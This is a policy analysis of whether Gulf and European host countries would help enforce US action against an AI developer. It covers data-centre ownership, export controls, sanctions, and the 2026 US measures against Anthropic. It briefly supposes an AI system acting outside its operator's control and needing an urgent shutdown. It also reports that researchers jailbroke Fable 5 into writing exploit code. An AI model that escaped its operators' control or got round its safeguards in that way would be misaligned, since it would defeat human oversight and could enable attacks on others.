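# Would Gulf and European host countries join US-led action against an AI developer?

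## What would Washington be asking a host country to do?

An AI developer is a company that builds leading AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude). Developers train and run these models on frontier compute, meaning large clusters of advanced chips in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Most of this compute is in the United States and some is in Europe, and companies are building large sites in the Gulf. A host state is a country where a developer's compute is located.

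To restrict or stop a developer, the US government could give orders to American companies, but it could not send American police into a building in Abu Dhabi or switch off a substation in Norway. It would need the host government to act, or at least to stand aside. A US-led action is a measure that Washington begins and then asks other governments to support or enforce. Washington already acted against one developer in June 2026, when it issued an order against Anthropic.

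### Why some of the computing is abroad

Electricity is the main reason developers build data centres abroad. They want to switch on their chips as early as possible, but in much of the United States a new site waits years for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. A one-year delay cost the American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than if its electricity price doubled. They put the typical wait from approval to running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, though the Emirati figure doesn't account for the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier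 AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists sovereign wealth, cheap energy and permissive siting rules among the Gulf's other attractions.

Governments want the computing too. Many pursue sovereign AI, the aim of controlling the computing, models and data their country depends on. Some also have privacy laws that require certain data to stay in the country.

Whether the machines are used for training or inference matters for any attempt to stop them. Training builds a model, which takes a long time on a very large cluster that can stand almost anywhere with enough power. Inference is running the finished model, and a developer can do it at many sites at once, each with its own copy. Brookings treats inference as more tied to place because a nearby site answers faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that speed hardly matters for most AI uses today but will matter more with robots, self-driving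 cars and live translation. They also consider 100 megawatts too little for frontier training now, which suggests that most of the smaller sites abroad are better suited to inference.

Stopping a training run interrupts work on a model that nobody uses yet, while stopping inference cuts off customers, who may include the host's own ministries, and leaves copies of the same model running in other countries.

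### The parties at one site

Several parties can have a role in a single data centre, as in Stargate UAE, a cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building outside Abu Dhabi. A landlord provides the land and buildings, another party owns the chips, an operator runs the site day to day, and the developer uses the computing. The host government has legal authority over everyone on the ground. One company may fill several of these roles, but developers often fill only one, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, finds that most of them do not own the chips they use.

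The landlord at Stargate UAE is G42, an Emirati AI company, which is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Epoch AI infers in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 probably owns the chips as well, but Oracle, the American cloud company, may own some of them. OpenAI, which is also the developer, and Oracle are to operate the cluster together, while Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the security and connections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*.

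The Emirati government is closely tied to the landlord. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the wider campus, planned at 5 gigawatts, as resting on an agreement between the two governments, so a request about this site would go from one of the project's sponsors to the other.

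Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will reach 1,000 megawatts in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion, with about 2 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). That would be about 4% of the roughly 52 million that the data centres Epoch AI tracks should hold by January 2028, on the projections that Globaïa (2026) reproduces. Comparing the site with the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave for the whole world would overstate its share, because the world total has more than tripled each year.

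The projection is also uncertain because it depends on eight more buildings beyond the first two, and the latest satellite image behind it, from November 2025, showed no clear sign of them. The reported export terms would let G42 and Oracle buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, about as many as the first 200 megawatts would use. Reaching 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028 would take much better chips or a larger allowance, and probably both.

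The campus is still smaller than planned. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the first two buildings, with room for 200 megawatts, were complete. That doesn't mean a cluster was running in them, and three weeks earlier Epoch AI still put the site's capacity at zero. After Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, Emirati officials began planning to spread the rest of the campus over several locations, some of them underground, The Straits Times reported. A later request to switch off the whole campus would then have to cover more sites.

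European sites divide the roles differently. In southern Norway the American cloud company CoreWeave has run a 42-megawatt cluster since July 2025, with its own chips in a building that it leases from Bulk Infrastructure, a local firm. Globaïa lists OpenAI as the user, but only as speculation. At Narvik in the north, the chips probably belong to Nscale, a British company, and the likely user is Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*. Washington could find itself telephoning London as well as Oslo about that one. (Norway is also outside the European Union.)

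### How much computing is abroad

About 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to the October 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5%. It expects Europe to have about 2 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, compared with 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of the year. Europe would have almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 if companies build most of what they have announced. The Gulf has announced much more capacity than it has in operation. The same forecast lists 5 gigawatts announced in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, but the new Emirati capacity at hand consists of the 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi and a 100-megawatt centre in Ajman that Nagraj described as about to be delivered. Saudi plans include 500 megawatts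 that the state-backed company Humain agreed to build for Elon Musk's xAI, Fortune (2025) reported. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI knows of are all American, and the largest, in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts.

A developer would therefore probably keep most of its computing if it lost every site in the Gulf and Europe, but it would find little abroad to replace its American sites. That could change by 2030. Washington can also reach some of the computing located abroad, because five American cloud companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, counting machines both in the United States and overseas.

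### Four requests

Washington's least demanding request would be for the host to let a US order to a US company take effect. Suppose the order tells OpenAI and Oracle to stop running a model. The two American companies are to operate Stargate UAE, so their own staff could shut the work down. (How far American powers over operators and chips extend is a matter of US law and export licences.) The UAE would only have to not interfere, for example by having a court order Oracle to honour its contract or a minister tell G42 to bring in other engineers to keep the model running. The country would lose a service and some income. If G42 does own the chips, it would keep them and could look for another tenant.

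A harder request is to stop local firms from supplying the developer. Washington would make it when the developer relies on a company that Washington can't give orders to, as with G42's buildings, Bulk's lease or the electricity from a state utility. The host government would have to make its own companies break contracts, and they would want to know who will compensate them. This might be easy in Abu Dhabi, given who controls G42. In Norway, a ministry would presumably need a law that lets it make a private landlord turn away a paying tenant.

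Washington might also want the host to halt a site by its own authority, by sending inspectors or ordering the grid company to cut the power. It would need this if the operator ignored the American order, or if nobody trusted the operator's word that the system was off. Host governments often have some power to do this. Brookings warns American readers that foreign governments may be able to compel companies to hand over data or alter operations, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a company with capital invested in a country is easier to inspect than one that serves it from abroad. But the host would have to make the decision itself and face the lawsuits if the alarm proved false. Halting a site is also a blunt measure, because a government that had come to depend on the site would cut off its own access. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished Stargate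 UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

The fourth request is to refuse to let the developer relocate to the host country. A company under pressure in the United States might try to move its engineers, its money and a copy of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The host would have to turn it away indefinitely. Hosts with computing capacity to sell would give up the most by refusing. The Saudi company DataVolt intends to sell all of the 1.5 gigawatts it plans at NEOM, a new city on the Red Sea, to customers abroad, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*. Humain wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034. Either company would be tempted to take a famous developer as a customer, if it could get the chips.

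The ranking is rough. A country with no spare power gives up little by promising not to take anyone in, and a country may lose less by halting a half-empty building than by breaking a large supply contract.

### Join, delay or refuse

A host joins if it enforces the measure within hours or days. It delays if it asks for evidence, terms or more time. It refuses if it says no or shelters the developer.

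Whether a government that does nothing has joined the action depends on what Washington wants. Inaction counts as joining if Washington only wants its order to OpenAI to take effect, but if it wants the power off at a site, a government that does nothing for a week has delayed, even if it voices support in the meantime. A host can also agree to one request and put conditions on another. For example, it might let an American operator shut down at once but ask for evidence before promising never to take the developer back.

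A host country's refusal would have limited effect if the developer itself obeys Washington. The host could keep the chips and try to run the cluster without the developer, but as Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe, a model on a local site falls behind unless its maker keeps updating it.

### Why Washington wants it stopped

A host would want to know the reason before it chose, and the reason could be one of three quite different things.

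The developer's system may have become dangerous, for instance because it is acting outside its operator's control. The host would then have its own stake in stopping it, since a system that threatens Americans may also threaten Emiratis or Norwegians. Washington would probably need the third request, a forced halt, in several countries at once, because the danger could continue if even one copy kept running. Proving the danger would be difficult because the evidence would be technical and the developer or US agencies would hold much of it. A government that took two weeks to examine that evidence might be acting reasonably and still be too late.

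Washington might instead be responding to a security leak, such as stolen model weights or chips passed to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), perhaps a third of all the computing there. Before the Gulf deals of 2025, the researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that Gulf states could also keep chips at home and sell China access to them over the internet. The host or one of its companies may be a suspect in such a case, so a request for help would be close to an accusation. That could make a government defensive, but it could also make it very quick to help, particularly the UAE, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

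Or Washington may simply have fallen out with the developer over a contract or something the developer refuses to do for the government. The host is then in no danger and has done nothing wrong, and the developer may be a good tenant. The host's only reason to help is its relationship with Washington. It might well choose not to interfere with an order to an American company, but see no reason to do more.

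A host country will not always be able to tell which of these grounds Washington is acting on. An American administration can cite national security for any of them, and may believe it each time. The host sees the stated reason and whatever evidence Washington provides. If it suspects that the last emergency was really a quarrel, it will ask more questions about the next one.

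## How much could Washington do without the host's help?

A host country's refusal matters only where Washington needs the host's help. Washington could probably stop a model within hours if an American company runs the machines. But where a local firm owns the chips and local staff run them, Washington's tools take months or years to work, and most of them rely on threatening to block the host's future purchases.

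### Orders to American companies

Washington's fastest tool is an order to an American company, such as the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Washington can enforce such an order on the company's operations abroad because its executives, its bank accounts and most of its business are in the United States, where courts can reach them. A developer can shut down its own software at a foreign site, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Both can be done quickly once the decision is made, and most of the delay would come from legal work.

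The order applies only to American companies. At Narvik it would bind Microsoft but not the British company Nscale, and binding Microsoft is enough as long as it obeys.

The host can also obstruct US action. If Washington ordered Oracle to shut down a cluster and an Emirati court ordered it to keep the cluster running, the company would have to break one country's law. It would probably side with Washington because it has far more to lose in the US, but its staff on the site might not.

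A developer that tried to escape Washington by moving its headquarters abroad would lose most of its computing. Anton Leicht considered such a move in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, just after the Pentagon announced that it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and thought it hopeless in the short run. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online in the United States, while all of Europe's public AI computing came to roughly 57,000 accelerators. Washington could also restrict a departed company's chip purchases and its remote use of American data centres.

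### Export licences and the approvals of November 2025

An export licence is US government permission to ship controlled goods such as AI chips abroad, often with conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and grants the licences. The controls also cover chips that factories in other countries make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by manufacturing in Taiwan.

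Washington's leverage is greatest before the chips are exported. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The amounts were small. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 such chips, so each company could fill around 70 megawatts at most. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

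Washington used the wait to get other concessions. Middle East Eye reported that an earlier licence for the UAE included no chips for G42, and that in return for the licence the Emiratis promised to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips.

The conditions give Washington leverage over a buyer after the chips are delivered, because a buyer that breaks them can expect penalties and no further licences. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute was still asking the Commerce Department to publish the conditions, so outsiders don't know the details. But if they only require G42 to guard the chips and report on them, the company could comply fully while running a model that Washington wanted stopped.

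European hosts mostly receive their chips without a licence, so they have no licence conditions to break. Washington could change that quickly, because a rule of November 2026 lets the Secretary of Commerce add a country to a list of places that need licences, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The list so far is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Adding Norway would be an extraordinary step against a NATO ally, and it would affect only chips that hadn't yet arrived.

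### The UAE joins Country Group A:5

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from two groups of countries that it restricts over missiles and over chemical and biological weapons to Country Group A:5, the category for close partners. Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology for the Emirati government and G42.

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) still requires a licence for advanced chips unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Other Emirati state-owned companies still need licences. Anthropic isn't on the list, though a developer that only rents time on somebody else's chips may not need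 to be.

G42's place on the list also lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. If G42 and Core42 haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means, and that approved buyers must still obey the general bans on dangerous end uses and on dealing in goods while knowing of a violation.

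BIS could remove G42 from the list sooner. The July rule took effect on the day BIS first posted it, without a public comment period, because the export-control statute exempts such rules from the usual procedure. A rule removing G42 could presumably take effect just as fast.

Critics think Washington gave away its leverage. Just Security argues that the administration gave up control over compute, possibly one of its most valuable assets in the coming years, and got no visible security commitments in return. The old licences limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and those limits ended with the licences. American officials also lost the chance to examine each sale, which would matter in a later dispute over a developer. Under the old system, Washington could ask for something each time G42 wanted a shipment and leave the application pending if it didn't like the answer.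 To apply the same pressure now, it has to take a privilege away from a partner it has just publicly rewarded.

One counterargument is that the change binds the UAE closer to the United States. The Middle East Institute made the same case for the 2025 approvals, arguing that the Gulf stays tied to American technology as it builds at gigawatt scale. A country with several gigawatts of Nvidia chips can't easily change supplier, so Washington would have more leverage over it than if it had sold the country very little. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. If that happens, Washington could give G42 orders directly, as it can with Oracle, and would have gained more than it lost.

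The critics are right about the lost scrutiny, but they overstate the rest, because Washington can revoke the approval, which expires in April anyway. Still, the UAE's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington is willing to cut it off, and each new American project in Abu Dhabi makes a cutoff more expensive for American companies.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia didn't get the same promotion, so Humain still has to go back to Washington for licences. Washington therefore keeps this older, slower form of leverage.

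Qatar got a larger allowance than either neighbour had in 2025, but with more conditions than the UAE has now. On 23 November 2026 Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance continuously.

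Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) compares this with the 35,000 chips each that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were allowed in 2025. The UAE figure is out of date because the July rule sets no number for G42. Morgan Lewis had expected other Gulf states to get similar rules, but Qatar's deal has a ceiling and a standing inspector. It also gives two-thirds of the chips to companies that must obey an American order. To stop a model in Doha, Washington would probably need the Qatari government's help only with the remaining third.

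### Rules on how a delivered chip is used

Until recently, US export law put few limits on whom a data centre could serve once it had its chips. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy.

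BIS narrowed this with a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this holds even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

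The new rule partly addresses Just Security's complaint about China, since it covers G42's data centres like any others. It doesn't help against an American developer using Emirati chips, because the customer would not be Chinese. But Washington has now claimed a say in how a foreign owner uses a chip years after buying it, and it could write a similar rule about a named developer. Somebody would certainly challenge such a rule, and Morrison Foerster already calls some of the November rule's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

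The same rule abolished a tool that might have been useful, the export category for AI model weights. The Biden administration created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration never enforced it. A developer that plans to send a copy of its model to Abu Dhabi now has one less regulation to comply with.

Washington has claimed authority over chips already in place, but it enforces that claim mainly by threatening to withhold future ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". For countries that tolerate evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower export-control status, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and firms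 involved. All of these except the import restrictions work by cutting off future American supplies.

### Future chips, parts and software support

Washington could halt new shipments to a large cluster within a day and tell American suppliers to stop supporting it almost as quickly. The operator relies on Nvidia and other suppliers for spares, software updates and engineers who know the equipment, so the cluster would gradually degrade as processors and network parts failed and the software grew old. It is hard to say how long a well-stocked operator could keep the machines running, but a cutoff would take too long to stop them in an emergency.

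The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has so far been careful about restricting chips that are already installed. Its May 2026 guidance confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they are, but it did not require data-centre operators acting in good faith to stop using their chips (BIS, 2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that this exemption also covered servicing and applied "until further notice". BIS evidently thinks it could restrict the use and repair of installed chips, but it chose not to in May.

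### Sanctions and taxes

Financial sanctions would take effect the day the Treasury announced them. They freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. Foreign banks usually drop the company too, because they need access to dollars. A private data-centre firm in Norway might give in within days. A state-backed company could hold out longer, since it can pay its engineers and its electricity bill in local currency.

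The Treasury would also hesitate to sanction G42, because the company is close to the ruling family and sanctions would mean a break with an ally as well as action against a data centre. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's strategy toward Iran.

A tax on building data centres abroad would be the slowest of these options. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would impose a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). He presented it as a way to help American AI compete with China. The tax would probably need an act of Congress, and it would not affect a cluster already running.

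Over several years the tax could weaken Washington's position. If American companies stopped building in the Gulf, Gulf governments would build with their own firms, and Washington would have fewer operators there that it could order to stop. It is unclear how serious the threat is, because three days later the Commerce Department agreed to allow 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar.

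### Chips that G42 owns and runs

The hard case is a site where no American company is in charge. Suppose G42 owns tens of thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi and Core42's local staff operate them. The chips are running copies of a model whose developer Washington wants to stop, and the Emirati government refuses to help.

On the first day, Washington orders the developer to stop. If the developer obeys, it withdraws its engineers, stops sending updates, and may be able to lock the model. But Core42's staff could keep running the model if the machines in Abu Dhabi hold a usable copy of the weights. If the developer is defying Washington, the order has no effect there.

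Within a week, BIS could take G42 off the approved list and Nvidia could stop dealing with the company. The Treasury might also announce sanctions. But the cluster would still be running about as well as on the first day, because the July rule gives Washington no way to switch off delivered chips remotely.

After some months, the staff would be stripping parts from some racks to keep others running, and customers with business in America would have left. After two or three years, the chips would be well behind those in other countries.

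This schedule would be fast enough if Washington were only in a dispute with the developer, because the developer would be losing customers and money throughout. It would be too slow for an out-of-control system that had to be shut down the same day. In that case, Washington would need somebody in Abu Dhabi with the authority to enter the building or cut its power.

The Emirati government would still have to decide whether protecting the cluster was worth it, because sheltering a developer now would put nearly all of the planned 5-gigawatt campus at risk. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the campus would need about 2.5 million. The 35,000 approved for G42 in 2025 are 1.4% of that, and Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had arrived before the July rule.

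### The obsolescing bargain

That could change as more chips arrive. The economist Raymond Vernon described the general pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and political economists call it the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't take its investment away, and the original bargain becomes obsolete. The host, which may have learned by then how to run the mine, can raise taxes, rewrite the contract or take the mine over.

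The land, buildings and power lines of a data centre fit this well, because they can't be moved and last for decades. A host that fell out with an American owner could seize them, along with the chips, and the owner could do little on site to stop it.

The chips fit it badly, because they lose their value so fast. The Middle East Institute notes that an advanced chip has only a short time at peak performance before the next generation comes out. If world AI computing goes on tripling each year, a host that can't get new chips will have a third of its present share after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. A copper mine that lost its foreign owner would still produce copper. A seized data centre would also go on producing, but the host would have the computing of an earlier year and no good way of replacing it. (It could turn to Chinese suppliers, at a price to its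 relations with Washington.)

The cases also differ in whose money is at stake. In Vernon's case, a foreign company pays for the mine, which gives the host leverage over the company. At Stargate UAE, much of the sunk money is Emirati, and the Americans are suppliers whom G42 will need again next year. Vernon's pattern applies better to CoreWeave in Norway, because CoreWeave would lose its chips if the government took over the building.

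The host gains bargaining power when the chips arrive, but only for a while, and using it means losing the next shipments. A government that cares mostly about its computing in 2030 has good reason not to use it. One that badly wants a particular model for the next six months might use it anyway, and six months would be far too long if the system were dangerous.

### Leicht on taking compute offline

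Leicht thinks hosts have more power than this implies. A country that hosts a developer's machines can switch them off, and he argues that a group of countries able to take 10% of the world's inference computing offline could push up prices everywhere, including in the United States, and hurt it as well. He compares them to OPEC members, some of which have gained a good deal of independence with single-digit shares of world oil supply. Hosting also helps a country hold a developer to its contracts, because the government can shut down the company's data centre if the company stops providing its latest model.

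No host is close to 10% today, and neither is Europe as a whole. Leicht has a coordinated group in mind, and he accepts that the United States could still pressure its members. The comparison with oil is also imperfect because the United States can build more data centres at home, although suddenly losing those abroad would hurt until it had built replacements.

The larger difficulty with Leicht's threat to switch machines off is that Washington would be asking the host to do exactly that. A host that wants to protect a developer has to keep the developer's machines running, which requires American parts, software and replacement chips. The threat would be useful only against another company's computing. If Washington asked a Gulf government to act against Anthropic, for example, the government could answer that it might switch off OpenAI's cluster too. Washington would have to take that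 seriously if the cluster was large and busy, but the government would also be warning every other American tenant that it might switch off their machines.

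## What did host governments do when Washington acted against Anthropic in 2026?

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from the company's two newest models. These two actions are the nearest precedents for a US-led action against a leading developer, although Washington never asked another government to stop a machine on its territory or claimed that a system had escaped control.

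### The Pentagon's designation

The first dispute was about a contract. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic wouldn't give way, so in February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its models. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. This barred the armed forces from using its models and defence contractors from using them in government work. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before.

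Anthropic sued, with mixed results. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

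Foreign governments had good reason to see this as a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic. The Pentagon objected to what Anthropic refused to do, and Chatham House points out that the company's engineers have reportedly kept helping the National Security Agency use one of its models in cyber operations.

### Britain's offer

Britain treated the designation as an opportunity. Officials at its technology ministry drew up proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and dual-list its shares in London and the United States. The prime minister's office supported the work, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, and officials planned to present the proposals to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei to invite the company to the city.

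The offer was modest. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain, and neither a bigger office nor a second listing would have moved any of its chips out of American data centres or put the company beyond the Pentagon's reach. Still, Britain was openly courting a company that its closest ally had just blacklisted, and it evidently didn't think the Pentagon's label obliged it to avoid the company.

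### Why no ally could have taken the company in

Some Europeans wanted to move all of Anthropic to Europe. Leicht thought a leading developer was mostly an enormous amount of computing power run by a relatively small organization, and that these Europeans were instead picturing a group of engineers who might prefer Paris to San Francisco. Europe had too few chips installed and couldn't catch up in time. Amazon was building a 2.2-gigawatt campus for Anthropic, which also had capacity coming from Google and from a separate $50 billion deal. Europe's most ambitious project, a 1-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had got no further than a memorandum of understanding. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

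Raising capital was another obstacle to moving. Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI, to attract the first investors looking for an AI stock. Moving would have meant winning over underwriters and investors again, for a listing on a weaker exchange that might not have happened until late 2027. Later events support Leicht on this point. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares, the largest initial offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It is hard to imagine a London listing raising close to that much.

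Leicht also expected Washington to retaliate if Anthropic tried to leave, going further than it had when it punished the company over a contract. Even an invitation that Anthropic declined could do harm. The White House knew that Anthropic couldn't leave, so an offer would give the company no bargaining power, and Anthropic would have to reject it publicly to avoid looking disloyal.

Leicht recommended that allies gradually attract a larger share of American developers' business through government contracts, pension fund investment, and easier rules on copyright, tax and power supply. He advised them to stay in close contact with Washington and present the effort as buying American. Britain's proposals were on roughly this scale but less discreet than he intended, because the Financial Times had reported them before Amodei arrived in London.

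### Europe's wait for Mythos

Most European governments wanted access that spring to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had announced it in April and given a preview to a small group of mostly American companies and agencies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before others had such a tool. Large American banks got access and European banks didn't, though many of them run on old software. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by 12 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without securing access.

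This was partly because Washington opposed giving Mythos to more users. So the White House already had a say in which foreigners could use the model weeks before it issued any formal order.

The Commission continued to press for access. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it would secure access if necessary once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, IAPP reported. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May, and within days Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA would be the first EU body to get it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

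ENISA was still arranging secure access when the June order came. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the agency among the bodies the order cut off. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official said in early June that the agency had no active access. The EU therefore seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was already using.

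### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

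Lutnick said he acted because of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He required a licence for any export and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model had identified several software flaws and, for one of them, written code to show how an attacker could use it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already got into Mythos.

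Anthropic complied but objected. Officials had given it only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter had no details of the security concern. The company said the flaws in question were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a fair and open process set out in law.

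Anthropic's later tests supported the technical objection. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model tested could write the same attack code, including Anthropic's own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The tests don't settle the separate suspicion that a Chinese group had got into Mythos.

From abroad it was hard to tell why Washington had acted. A possible leak to China was a serious reason, but the same administration had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, used the occasion to post that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown the company out. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told his followers he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Foreign ministries with less knowledge of Washington were unlikely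 to have a clearer view.

### Why both models went dark for everyone

The order let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone late that evening. Its other models stayed available, so no data centre had to close in any country.

Washington sent a letter to Anthropic in San Francisco, and the company withdrew two models from its own service, so Washington never needed a host government's help.

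Anthropic's compliance mattered because the order's legal basis was doubtful. Export-control experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that the regulations didn't cover remote access over the internet, which is how people normally use a model. Leicht had assumed in March that Washington could restrict such access quite easily. Anthropic complied within hours and sent staff to negotiate, so the legal doubt didn't delay the order. If a developer had kept its models running while it fought in court, the order could have been far less effective, and Washington might then have wanted help from abroad.

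There is no sign that Washington consulted any host government beforehand, and host governments found out when the models stopped working. Washington also skipped the usual review at home. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that a letter of this kind doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). This makes the letter faster to issue, but it bypasses the State Department, which is responsible for dealing with allies.

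### London asks for an exemption

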